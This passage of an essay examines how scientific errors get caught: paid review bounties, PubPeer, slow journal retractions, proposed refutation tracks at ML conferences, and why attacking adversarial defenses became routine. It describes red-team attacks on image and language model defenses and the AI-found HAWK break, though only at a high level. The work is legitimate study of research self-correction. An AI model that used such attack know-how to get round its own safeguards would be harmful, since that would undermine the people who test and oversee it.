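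The other winner, Kate Laskowski, learned in 2019 that a dataset from her collaborator Jonathan Pruitt contained unexpected duplicate values. She investigated, announced the first retraction on Twitter, and eventually lost all three papers they had written together. When the retractions began, Pruitt denied fabricating data, but his university later found that he had done so in several papers. Laskowski had expected the retractions to end her career, but her colleagues supported her, and she now teaches an undergraduate course called "Data Detectives". The award goes to people whose careers survived, so these two cases don't show how often that happens.

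### Paying people to find mistakes

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. In February 2024 the psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues started ERROR, a similar programme for research. Authors receive 250 Swiss francs for submitting a paper, and a reviewer who finds a mistake in it receives 250 to 2,000 francs, according to Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024). According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, a reviewer whose work leads ERROR to recommend a retraction receives a further $2,835.

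Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the team planned 100 reviews over four years. Its budget of 250,000 francs allows an average of 2,500 francs per review. Repeating the experiments in a single cancer paper cost about 20 times as much.

The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes the first completed review, from May 2024. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel on how the brain stops an action. Part of the paper surveyed earlier studies, and Poldrack checked a tenth of them. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some missed studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees check every study in the survey. They found more mistakes and made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere without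 either noticing. The journal's editor decided the paper didn't need a correction.

Poldrack called the work more fun than ordinary peer review. ERROR can examine a paper only if its authors agree, and anyone with something to hide will presumably refuse, so the programme's error rates will probably be too low to represent psychology as a whole. Wessel offered a paper he had written alone, so that no former student looking for a job would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. The programme also aims to estimate whether finding errors saves more money than it costs, which was still a goal in Elson, Hussey and colleagues' abstract for a 2026 talk, *ERЯOR*.

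The Medical Evidence Project, which Heathers launched in 2025, doesn't need the authors' consent. It has a $900,000 start-up grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Institute for Replication. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Research how to spot errors in medical publications*, the project concentrates on papers behind clinical guidelines and standard treatments, where a false result could harm patients.

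Heathers proposed on his blog that the team write a report on a problem, pay reviewers to check the report if the problem is serious enough, and then go straight to the press. He wants to avoid journals and universities because they may take years to act while doctors go on following a bad guideline. He took the idea from "full disclosure" in computer security, the practice of publishing a flaw as soon as possible so that users can protect themselves. This lets the project move quickly, but a wrongly accused researcher may first hear about the accusation from a journalist.

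One early product is GRIM-U, which extends the GRIM test to a common method for comparing two groups by rank. The program exploits the fact that small groups allow only a limited number of orderings. Ten people in two groups of five can come out in

$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

different ways. If there are no ties, only the two most extreme of these can give the smallest possible two-sided p-value, which is $2/252\approx 0.008$. A paper that reports p = .001 for such a comparison must contain a mistake.

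### Whether payment encourages exaggeration

A reviewer who is paid more for finding a serious error has a reason to exaggerate a minor one. In *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, on Digital Science's company blog, one contributor worries that people might look for errors for profit rather than for the good of science. ERROR tries to prevent exaggeration by deciding the severity itself. According to the University of Bern, it also pays authors if their work proves reliable, so they have a reason to contest an inflated charge. Poldrack reported only minor errors, although a major one would have earned him more. But he is a tenured professor with a reputation to protect and may not have cared about the money.

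ERROR also has some stake in finding errors. Elson hopes to persuade funders that looking for them is worth paying for, and serious errors would help him make that case. The same problem affects the Medical Evidence Project, whose success, Heathers writes, will affect whether anyone funds such work again. A project that found nothing wrong with medical guidelines would have trouble raising more money.

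A flat fee avoids part of the difficulty. In its early days the Institute for Replication paid $5,000 per study, whatever the replicators found, Klemin reports. But even unpaid critics have reasons to exaggerate, since journals seem to prefer replications that overturn a result. An attacker in machine learning would likewise rather report 0% robust accuracy than 11%. But the defenders can run the attack themselves, as Stanislav Fort did, which limits exaggeration. A paid reviewer who has to publish her code and reasoning faces a similar check.

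AI has created a different problem for people who offer money for finding mistakes. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi promised $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. In *I Paid the Clanker* (FQxI, 2026), he describes how an AI agent claimed the prize 19 years later. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, famous for sending small rewards to readers who find errors in his books, had to stop accepting reports temporarily in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that readers using language models were sending them faster than he could check them. ERROR is less likely to be overwhelmed because it chooses both the papers and the reviewers, but an open bounty on the whole literature would need people to verify every reported error.

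## Where critiques are published and what they change

A critic who has found a mistake in a paper still has to reach the people who rely on it. She can try posting her critique in several places, including arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share papers without peer review.

| Route | Who decides whether it appears | Can the critic be anonymous? | Where can the authors reply? | Will readers of the paper see it? |
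|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal comment | The editor, often after peer review | Seldom | In the journal | Usually, if the journal links it to the paper |
| PubPeer post | Moderators, who don't judge the science | Yes | On the same page | Only if they check PubPeer or use its browser extension |
| Complaint to an employer | The university, which may publish nothing | Sometimes | In the inquiry | Only if a journal then adds a notice |
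| Blog post | The blogger | Yes | In the comments, if the blogger allows them, or elsewhere | Only if they search for it |
| arXiv paper | Moderators, who check that it is a genuine research paper | No | In a paper of their own | Only if they look up later work |
| Public review page | The conference | It varies | On the same page | Only if they open the reviews |
| Code repository | Its owner, usually the authors under criticism | Yes, under a pseudonym | On the same page | Only if they visit the code |

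### Comments in journals

A journal comment has the best chance of reaching the paper's readers, but many journals don't take comments. Metascience's *How should journals handle scientific criticism* describes a study of 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines. 37% of the journals accepted no critiques, and some of the others limited critiques to as few as 175 words or accepted them only within two weeks of publication. About 1.9% of 2,066 articles from 2018 had drawn a published critique. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques the study found, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions hadn't changed.

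Medicine is the field most open to critiques, but it also has the tightest limits on them. According to the study's abstract for the Peer Review Congress, all 15 clinical journals accepted critiques, and 13% of their articles had one. The typical limits were 400 words and four weeks. In economics, Thomas Herndon's team published its critique of Reinhart and Rogoff three years after the original paper.

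Psychology journals are less open to critiques. *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique?* found that in 2023 only 23% of a random sample of journals, and 38% of the most prominent ones, explicitly offered a way to submit a critique. In two samples of 101 articles each, one article had a published critique. These counts don't show how many critiques editors rejected, and researchers may have submitted very few.

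Some journals have closed routes for publishing critiques. Whamond (2026), in *Post-publication reviewing*, compared a handful of policies with records from an earlier study. Since 2019, *Science* had dropped its "technical comments", *Current Biology* had made its correspondence section invitation-only, and three publishers had stopped taking comments on their websites. When she asked two publishers why, Elsevier said too few people had used the comments, and the American Psychological Association didn't answer. She also found one journal that had added an option. Her comparison was small and informal, but anyone can check the policies.

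A journal may agree with critics and still not warn its readers. *Who Cares About Publication Integrity?* (Grey, Avenell and Bolland, 2022) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) whose authors had reportedly screened more than 20,000 titles and finished and submitted the work in under four months. Critics immediately questioned its reliability. The journal confirmed their concerns but took no public action for more than a year. The editors may have been waiting for the authors or their employers, but meanwhile doctors could read the paper without any warning.

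Critics who write to a journal in confidence also risk being identified. Retraction Watch's *Authors respond with ‘a bit like a threat’* (2026) describes a physics journal that revealed a postdoctoral researcher's identity to a paper's authors. In Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026), a journal's correction notice included an e-mail from the authors that named the sleuth without her permission. The publisher called it an "administrative error".

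### PubPeer, employers and blogs

PubPeer accepts comments on any publication. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, a comment should contain "facts, logic and publicly verifiable information", and moderators don't review the science. The site recommends Tor, software that hides a user's location, to people who need to stay anonymous. PubPeer e-mails a paper's authors as soon as a comment appears, and they can reply and post data (Indiana University, 2022).

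According to statistics published in November 2026, 20,784 papers had PubPeer comments, typically ten months before they were retracted (Retraction Watch, *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?*, 2026). That is about a third of the 59,843 papers journals have retracted since PubPeer opened in 2012. Another 12,000 had comments before a correction.

The share is higher among influential papers. Dorothy Bishop looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025, and found earlier PubPeer comments on 58% of them. Her blog post *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (deevybee, 2026) also reports that ten people were the first to comment on 27% of the papers. The true concentration could be greater, because many commenters change pseudonyms.

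Both sets of figures cover only papers that journals had already acted on, so they don't show how often a comment leads a journal to act. The animal studies of brain injury that Aquarius and colleagues examined are more useful for that. All but seven of the 243 problematic papers had a PubPeer post, and the team also alerted the journals. Besides the corrections and retractions, seven papers received an expression of concern and five a pop-up notice saying the publisher was investigating. Roughly two-thirds had no notice of any kind. One journal replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice only after the team complained.

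A 2014 study by Brookes, which the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *Internet publicity of data problems and corrective actions*, found that journals, authors and institutions took more corrective action when people had discussed a paper's data problems in public. Publicity may have prompted some of that action, but the finding is only a correlation, and people may be more likely to discuss the clearest cases.

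A critic can also complain to the authors' university, which can demand the original files. But the university has its own reputation to protect and may keep the complaint private for a long time, as Harvard did with Data Colada's.

Universities don't always examine all the papers they should, either. *Ten years later* (2023) followed 300 papers by a research group with known misconduct, after critics had reported nearly all of them. By April 2023, neither a publisher nor a university had assessed 91 of the papers. The share that each of the four universities had assessed ranged from 14% to 61%. Institutions complain about the volume of work, and *The PubPeer conundrum* (2024) argues that treating every PubPeer comment about data as a possible misconduct allegation has overwhelmed them.

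Blogs let a critic bypass all these gatekeepers and publish at any length on the day she finishes. She decides whether to ask the paper's authors for a response first, but she may have to defend the post in court, as Data Colada did. In *Position*, a paper about machine learning conferences, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call criticism on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice". They worry that the person with more followers wins, whatever the evidence. They also point out that researchers who published a flawed paper can dismiss a blog post because it lacks peer review and wait for people to lose interest.

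### What a journal can do to a paper

If a journal decides that a critic is right, it has three main formal options:

- A *correction* fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest standing.
- An *expression of concern* warns readers that the paper may be unreliable. Editors use it while they investigate, or when they can't get enough evidence to decide.
- A *retraction* tells readers not to rely on the paper. The paper normally stays online with a label, so that people who have cited it can see what happened.

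Expressions of concern can far outnumber retractions. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* counts 270 expressions of concern and 64 retractions for papers from one French institute, in a dispute over whether researchers had the required ethical approval.

Some publishers use weaker notices that readers may never find. In July 2019, critics wrote to 20 publishers about 172 clinical trials by a single research group. Slides presented to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show that two publishers responded with "editors notes" or "notes of concern", none of which appeared in PubMed, where many doctors search for research. Five years after the complaint, most of the problematic papers had not been retracted. By then, 888 systematic reviews had cited the trials, according to a second set of slides presented there.

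The largest recent test of how journals handle complaints comes from women's health. Between 2017 and 2024, Ben Mol's team in Australia reported 891 suspect papers to 206 journals. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, found that 263 papers, or 30%, had received a decision by April 2024:

| Decision | Papers |
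|---|---|
| Retraction | 152 |
| Expression of concern | 75 |
| Correction | 6 |
| No action needed | 30 |
| Still pending | 628 |

Allowing for the pending cases, they estimate a median wait of 38 months. Journals decided only 13% of the cases within a year.

The 30% understates how many papers will eventually get a decision, because the team sent about 70% of its complaints in 2022 or later. Journals had decided on 46 of the 62 papers it reported in 2020. Editors upheld most of the complaints they resolved, though they may have dealt with the clearest ones first. Some of the delay is evidently avoidable, since the publisher Karger resolved seven of its nine cases, in a median of seven months, while Termedia resolved none of its 11.

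Delays in this field can affect patients. Shivantha and colleagues mention that guidelines on a device used in some caesarean births changed only after a journal retracted the most influential trial. Critics had raised concerns about the trial five years earlier.

In November 2026 the National Academies published a committee report on corrections and retractions. According to the Chinese news report *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), the committee recommends that editors finish most reviews of a complaint about a single paper within 12 weeks, and nearly all within six months. The wait in Mol's study was almost 14 times the 12-week target. The committee also wants journals to disclose when they first learned of a problem, and to look for problems themselves, for example by monitoring sites where people discuss published papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals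 follow, asks for a prompt response but sets no deadline.

The research ethics specialist C. K. Gunsalus welcomed the timetable but warned that some other recommendations repeat familiar norms that are hard to enforce. The academies soon had to follow their own advice when they delayed the report's release by five days because some references gave authors' first names wrongly (National Academies, *Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026).

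### Fast attacks on papers that stay unmarked

In machine learning, a critic can publish much faster than a journal would allow. Carlini didn't need an editor's approval to publish his attacks on AmI and Sabre, and the Sabre attack came out before the conference met. Authors can also correct an arXiv paper quickly by posting a new version, and the old one stays available for comparison.

A paper proposing a defense normally stays in the conference proceedings unchanged after an attack breaks the defense. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove an accepted paper, and no procedure for attaching a correction. They can't make authors withdraw a paper, and authors seldom do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. No conference appears to have retracted a defense paper, or put a notice on one, because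 an attack defeated the defense.

Retraction would often be the wrong remedy. If designers tested their defense with a weak attack and reported the result accurately, their data are genuine even though their conclusion is mistaken, and other researchers may still learn something from the method. A link to the attack that broke the defense would be enough to warn readers. A formal correction is more justified for Sabre's paper, because it reports accuracy that no classifier could achieve.

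When a paper doesn't link to its critiques, readers have to search for them. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a 2019 critique of a famous paper on why altered images fool models. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Some of that gap is normal, because researchers have more reasons to cite an influential theory than an objection to it. Another example is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method with nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments on different websites.

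ICLR comes closest to having an official place for criticism, because it lets the public comment on submissions while reviewers are considering them. Schaeffer says he used a public comment to show that a 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. By his account, the official handling the paper then rejected it but was overruled, and the conference selected the paper for special attention. He and his colleagues acknowledge that such stories probably have another side.

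### A conference track for refutations

In June 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, a separate category of papers with its own reviewers' instructions. It would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher submits a critique of an influential machine learning paper, possibly one of her own.
2. Reviewers judge whether the critique is correct, deals with a central claim, matters to the field and would help later research. They reject minor quibbles and personal attacks.
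3. The authors of the criticised paper take part in the review and can respond.
4. If the conference accepts the critique, it links the critique to the original paper.

They chose the name because rerunning the code is often not enough. A result can be reproducible while the conclusion is wrong, as Carlini found with the honeypot defense.

The researchers who proposed the review process also wrote a sample submission. It critiques a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025, as it does with only a small share of accepted papers. They examined the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that its central claim lacked support. The sample shows that outsiders can do this kind of work with public materials, but it doesn't show how well the proposed review would work, because the sample had not been reviewed that way.

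Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and that rivals could organise campaigns against highly cited authors. They also note that a refutation can be wrong, citing the attack that Zhang's team had to correct. They hope strict standards and participation by the criticised authors would limit these problems.

They also answer the objection that conferences already publish important critiques, such as the prize-winning attack on masked gradients. In their experience, reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticized, or have ties to its authors. A separate track would at least give reviewers instructions for judging critiques.

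Finding those reviewers would be harder. According to the proposal, NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025 and the field has too few qualified reviewers. Refutations need particularly careful reviewers, because finding an error like the one Fort found may require rerunning an attack. The track would also be slower than arXiv, and because it favours critiques of influential work, most of the obscure defenses would remain unmarked. Conferences could fix part of the problem with less effort by linking papers to published attacks, without creating a track.

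Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025. No major conference appears to have adopted it by late 2026, but NeurIPS has tried something similar. NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, is an official track at the December 2026 meeting in Sydney. The organisers say a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

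The new track lets critics present their work at a leading conference, but it is narrower than the proposed one. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to be accepted first by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the study doesn't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The study must concern papers published in 2025 or later, which rules out AmI, Sabre and all the defenses that Tramèr's team weakened in 2020. An attack on a newer defense might qualify as a test of whether the defense's results generalise. But the call includes no plan to put a notice on the original paper, so a reader who downloads the paper on a broken defense from the proceedings would still have to find the attack on their own.

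## Why breaking became routine in adversarial robustness

Researchers openly attack each other's defenses, and the designers mostly accept the results, though conference proceedings may carry no warning about a broken defense. Five explanations seem reasonable. The field may have inherited the habit from cryptography. Critics can easily get the defense they want to test, one working attack can refute a claim, attackers earn credit, and a successful attack doesn't suggest that anyone was dishonest. All five are true of adversarial robustness to some degree, so studying this field alone can't show which ones matter. Fields where only some of them are true are more informative.

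### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can change a leaked key far faster than they can replace a whole system.

In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to machine learning. They told designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defense works. A designer may keep a small secret, but it has to be easy to replace and hard to extract. For example, a defense that adds the same secret numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract it from what she sees to recover the secret.

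The principle makes adaptive attacks fair, so a detector's designers can't object that a real attacker wouldn't have known about the detector.

Researchers still had to be reminded to test defenses against attackers who know about them. When Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017, they began with an attacker who didn't know about the detector, to show that some failed even then. The 2019 guidance expresses regret that the paper didn't make this purpose explicit, and discourages others from citing it to justify such weak tests.

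Adversarial robustness got its habit of breaking defenses partly from people who brought a security mindset to the field. Carlini wrote in 2020 that researchers from machine learning find this mindset hard to adopt. People who have it also apply it outside adversarial robustness. In 2022 a major conference gave an award to a paper claiming that training on a condensed dataset protects privacy. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, Carlini and others responded that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative.

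### Contests that invite attacks

Cryptographers also hold public contests in which anyone may attack the entries. In 2017, NIST, the US standards agency, published 69 candidate schemes for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) found that researchers had broken 33 of them by November 2023. They broke 21 during the first round and 12 of the remaining 48 later. Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if attacking its smallest version takes less work than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. Some of these attacks are therefore still too slow to run.

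NIST chose 28 of the original schemes for the second round, and researchers later broke ten of those (36%), compared with 25% of all the schemes that survived the first round. Bernstein, who is critical of NIST, suggests that it may have valued speed over security. But four of the ten were related schemes that were broken together, so these percentages are weaker evidence against NIST's choices than they appear.

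No one can calculate a comparable failure rate for image defenses, because no organiser publishes a fixed list of them and asks researchers to attack every one. NIST continues to make such requests in cryptography. Liu's (2025) message to its public mailing list, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers to attack the current signature candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

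### HAWK

HAWK, submitted by ten cryptographers, was one of those candidates. It is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 14, 2026) lists HAWK among the nine.

HAWK uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a secret key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers provided a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers.

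Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, also looked for weaknesses in it. He and Daniël van Gent showed that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker solve a problem of about half the size. Pulles presented this work at a NIST conference in September 2025 (Pulles, 2025, *Hawk*). He and van Gent said it did not affect HAWK at the time because they had no such symmetry to use.

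In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can recover a key by finding shortest vectors in a lattice of

$$\frac{n}{2}+1$$

dimensions, where $n$ is 256 for HAWK-256. That gives 129 dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the dimension, so the saving is enormous. The estimate for HAWK-256 fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

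Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The lattice problem shrank by about half, but the estimated exponents fell by less. For the two versions proposed for real use, the exponents fell from 150 to 108 and from 288 to 182, so both versions are still impractical to attack.

In June 2026, Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers, who helped verify it. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They confirmed the weakness and said straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now marks HAWK as withdrawn.

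In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026), an outside critic like Anthropic, refuted a separate claim that HAWK had certain extra security properties.

HAWK shows how far cryptographers have taken the tradition, since its designers supplied a target and one of them contributed to work that led to the attack. But it can't show that the tradition itself makes attacks routine, because a contest entry also gives critics easy access, a precise claim to attack and a result they can publish, and nobody suspected HAWK's designers of dishonesty.

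### When open data and code weren't enough

Economics is a better test of whether easy access to data and code is enough to make checking routine. Most recent papers in its leading journals come with both, yet economists did not check one another's work on a large scale until the Institute for Replication organised them. Similarly, Miguel and Kremer had shared the deworming data for years before a funder paid for the reanalysis that started the dispute.

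Machine learning researchers outside security often release code too, which makes their work another useful comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimizer, a method for adjusting a model during training, that seemed to outperform a widely used one. A researcher found the comparison was unfair because the older optimizer was badly tuned. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying the research community wouldn't value the publication.

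Critics re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, and concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements their designers had claimed. Some of the papers were six years old. These cases show that available code doesn't guarantee a timely refutation. They don't show how often flawed papers escape criticism, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose them to argue for a new conference track.

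Access still matters, because critics can't attack a defense whose code doesn't run or repeat a cancer experiment without the cells. Easy access therefore looks close to necessary for routine attacks, but economics shows that it isn't sufficient.

### What one working attack can refute

The designer of a defense claims that no change within the stated limit will fool the model, so a single working attack makes the claim false. Designers usually report robust accuracy rather than perfect protection, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on many pictures, but each success is easy to check. Economists, by contrast, usually make claims about averages, so one Italian firm that sent managers to America and then went bankrupt would not refute a claim that such firms did better on the whole.

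This also explains why someone has to search for failures deliberately. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would reveal the fault with a probability of only

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, while an attacker looks for exactly the inputs that fail.

The claim has to be precise, though. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to state a *threat model*: what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, they write, a defense is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Carlini ran into this problem with AmI, whose designers had not said how much an attacker could change the photographs.

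Anthropic's July announcement allows a comparison within cryptography because it included two attacks found by the same model. One was the attack on HAWK, and the other was an improved attack on a weakened AES-128, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Anthropic's code for the HAWK attack recovers a key for HAWK-256 in under four hours on a large server, then uses it to sign a message that NIST's reference software accepts. The AES attack would require about $2^{105}$ chosen messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run it in full. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

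The cryptographer Matthew Green draws the same contrast on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). He writes that if an attack runs, the attackers can just send others the code to check, but if it exists only on paper, experts have to follow the argument. Because a working attack is much easier to verify, critics would have good reason to prefer targets they can run, though Green's comparison doesn't show that researchers attack such targets more often.

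Carlini wrote in 2024 that in most fields a researcher who thinks a colleague is wrong can only "complain bitterly", but in security "you can just break it". Image sleuths have a similar advantage when they find two matching pictures, but the match only shows that the figure is wrong, and the finding may still be right.

### Credit and suspicion

The role of credit is harder to assess. Attackers have won prizes, but for papers that did more than break a defense. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a single break seldom counts as a research contribution. Credit can therefore explain why attackers publish large collections of breaks, but not why Carlini keeps attacking single defenses such as Sabre.

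The replication games come closest to an experiment on whether credit attracts people to replication. Economists already had the data and code when the Institute for Replication began offering co-authorship, and thousands of researchers have since taken part. But the Institute also provided teammates, a deadline, a standard report and the option of anonymity. Any of these could have attracted participants, so the effect of credit alone is unknown.

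The absence of suspicion probably explains more about how designers respond than about why critics attack, since a designer can accept such criticism without admitting to anything worse than a weak test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method may be useful for interpreting models and generating images, even though it offers little protection. It also points out that adversarial training, the main defense that survived, revived an idea that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

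But people don't always respond calmly when someone points out an innocent error, as the objections to statcheck and the dispute over Ciacci's paper show. Even in machine learning, several people Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publishing his account of the Sabre dispute, and he didn't expect it to make him any friends.

### Which explanations survive

The table compares six kinds of research. The entries are rough judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

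| What critics examine | Cheap access | One test can refute a claim | Credit for critics | Errors usually seem innocent | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defenses | Usually | Yes | Mainly for breaking several | Yes | A few people attack, and designers mostly accept the results |
| Cryptographic contest entries | Yes | Yes, if the attack runs | Yes | Yes | Researchers attack at the organiser's invitation |
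| Other machine learning | Often | Sometimes | Little | Usually | Refutations appear in scattered places |
| Recent economics papers | Often | Seldom | Little without an organiser | Usually | Many take part once someone organises them |
| Biomedical images | Yes | The figure, but often not the finding | Little | No | A few sleuths report many papers, and journals respond slowly |
| Cancer experiments | No | Seldom | Little | Usually | A funded project repeats a small selection |

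Two explanations for why breaking became routine hold up best: critics have easy access to the work they are testing, and its claims are easy to refute. Both conditions hold in the two fields where attack is routine, and without either one, a refutation is slower or easier to dispute. The cases of economics and biomedical images show that neither condition is enough alone.

Cryptography's influence is a plausible explanation for why breaking became routine, and the 2019 guidance documents that influence directly. But its effect can't be separated from the effect of the claims themselves, because anyone who promises security against every attacker invites attacks, even if they know nothing about cryptography. A fair test would need a field with equally precise claims and equally open software but no ties to security, and none of the six fields in the table meets those conditions.

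Credit and the absence of suspicion are also unproven as causes, though plausible. Either could just as easily be a result of routine attacks. Once people expect most defenses to fail, designers have less reason to feel disgraced when theirs do, and conferences have more reason to reward people who explain the failures.

### How few people do it

Breaking defenses became routine, but the practice depends on surprisingly few people. By May 2024, Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses and estimated that he had spent nearly a quarter of his life on such work. He thought hundreds or even thousands of people could do the same, and found it "wild" that dozens weren't racing to break papers from the most prestigious conferences.

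He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a defense from one of four top security conferences and sent him the attack before he posted his own. The offer was partly a joke, but he wouldn't have needed to make it if breaking such defenses had been an established practice.

Counts of broken defenses also suggest that outsiders have refuted only a small share of those published. The AutoAdvExBench paper cites five works for its total of just over thirty ineffective defenses, and Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of those works. Adding seven defenses from the 2018 study of masked gradients, which is not among the five, would bring the total to about forty. That is about 2.4% of the 1,652 papers that may propose an image defense. The real share is probably higher, because the list of attacks is incomplete and some of the 1,652 papers propose nothing new, but it would have to be about ten times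 higher to reach a quarter.

The 2019 guidance also estimates that about one paper re-evaluates defenses for every ten that propose them. A single re-evaluation can cover a dozen defenses, so outsiders may test more than a tenth of them.

Carlini helped compile all these counts and may know his own work best, but other people also found flaws. The 2019 guidance cites 17 papers that found faulty or incomplete tests, and he was an author of nearly half. Nasr and colleagues cite 12 papers, none with Carlini as lead author, that broke related kinds of protection, such as methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge or for hiding whose data it was trained on.

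Adversarial robustness stands out because critics can publish an attack quickly, under their own names, and usually expect the designers to accept it. The number of its papers that outsiders check is not unusual. Image sleuths in biomedicine have challenged far more, including hundreds in a single study by Elisabeth Bik's team.

Cryptography has a shortage of critics too. Green writes that too few people have analysed even the older problems behind public-key encryption for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and he thinks the attack that ended the scheme mostly combined well-known tools.

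Attackers have also had limited influence on how designers test their own work. Designers had tried some kind of adaptive attack on ten of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr's team studied in 2020. Yet by 2025, designers of language model defenses were again relying on fixed lists of old attacks or on general-purpose attacks run with little computing power.

Nasr and colleagues blame this partly on the difficulty of attacking text, for which automatic methods are slow, computationally demanding and often worse than a skilled human. Designers tested their defenses less rigorously once attacks became harder, which suggests that the security tradition wasn't enough to keep standards high and that easy attacks had done much to maintain them. But language models also attracted many newcomers, who may never have learned the tradition, and the evidence can't separate the two explanations.
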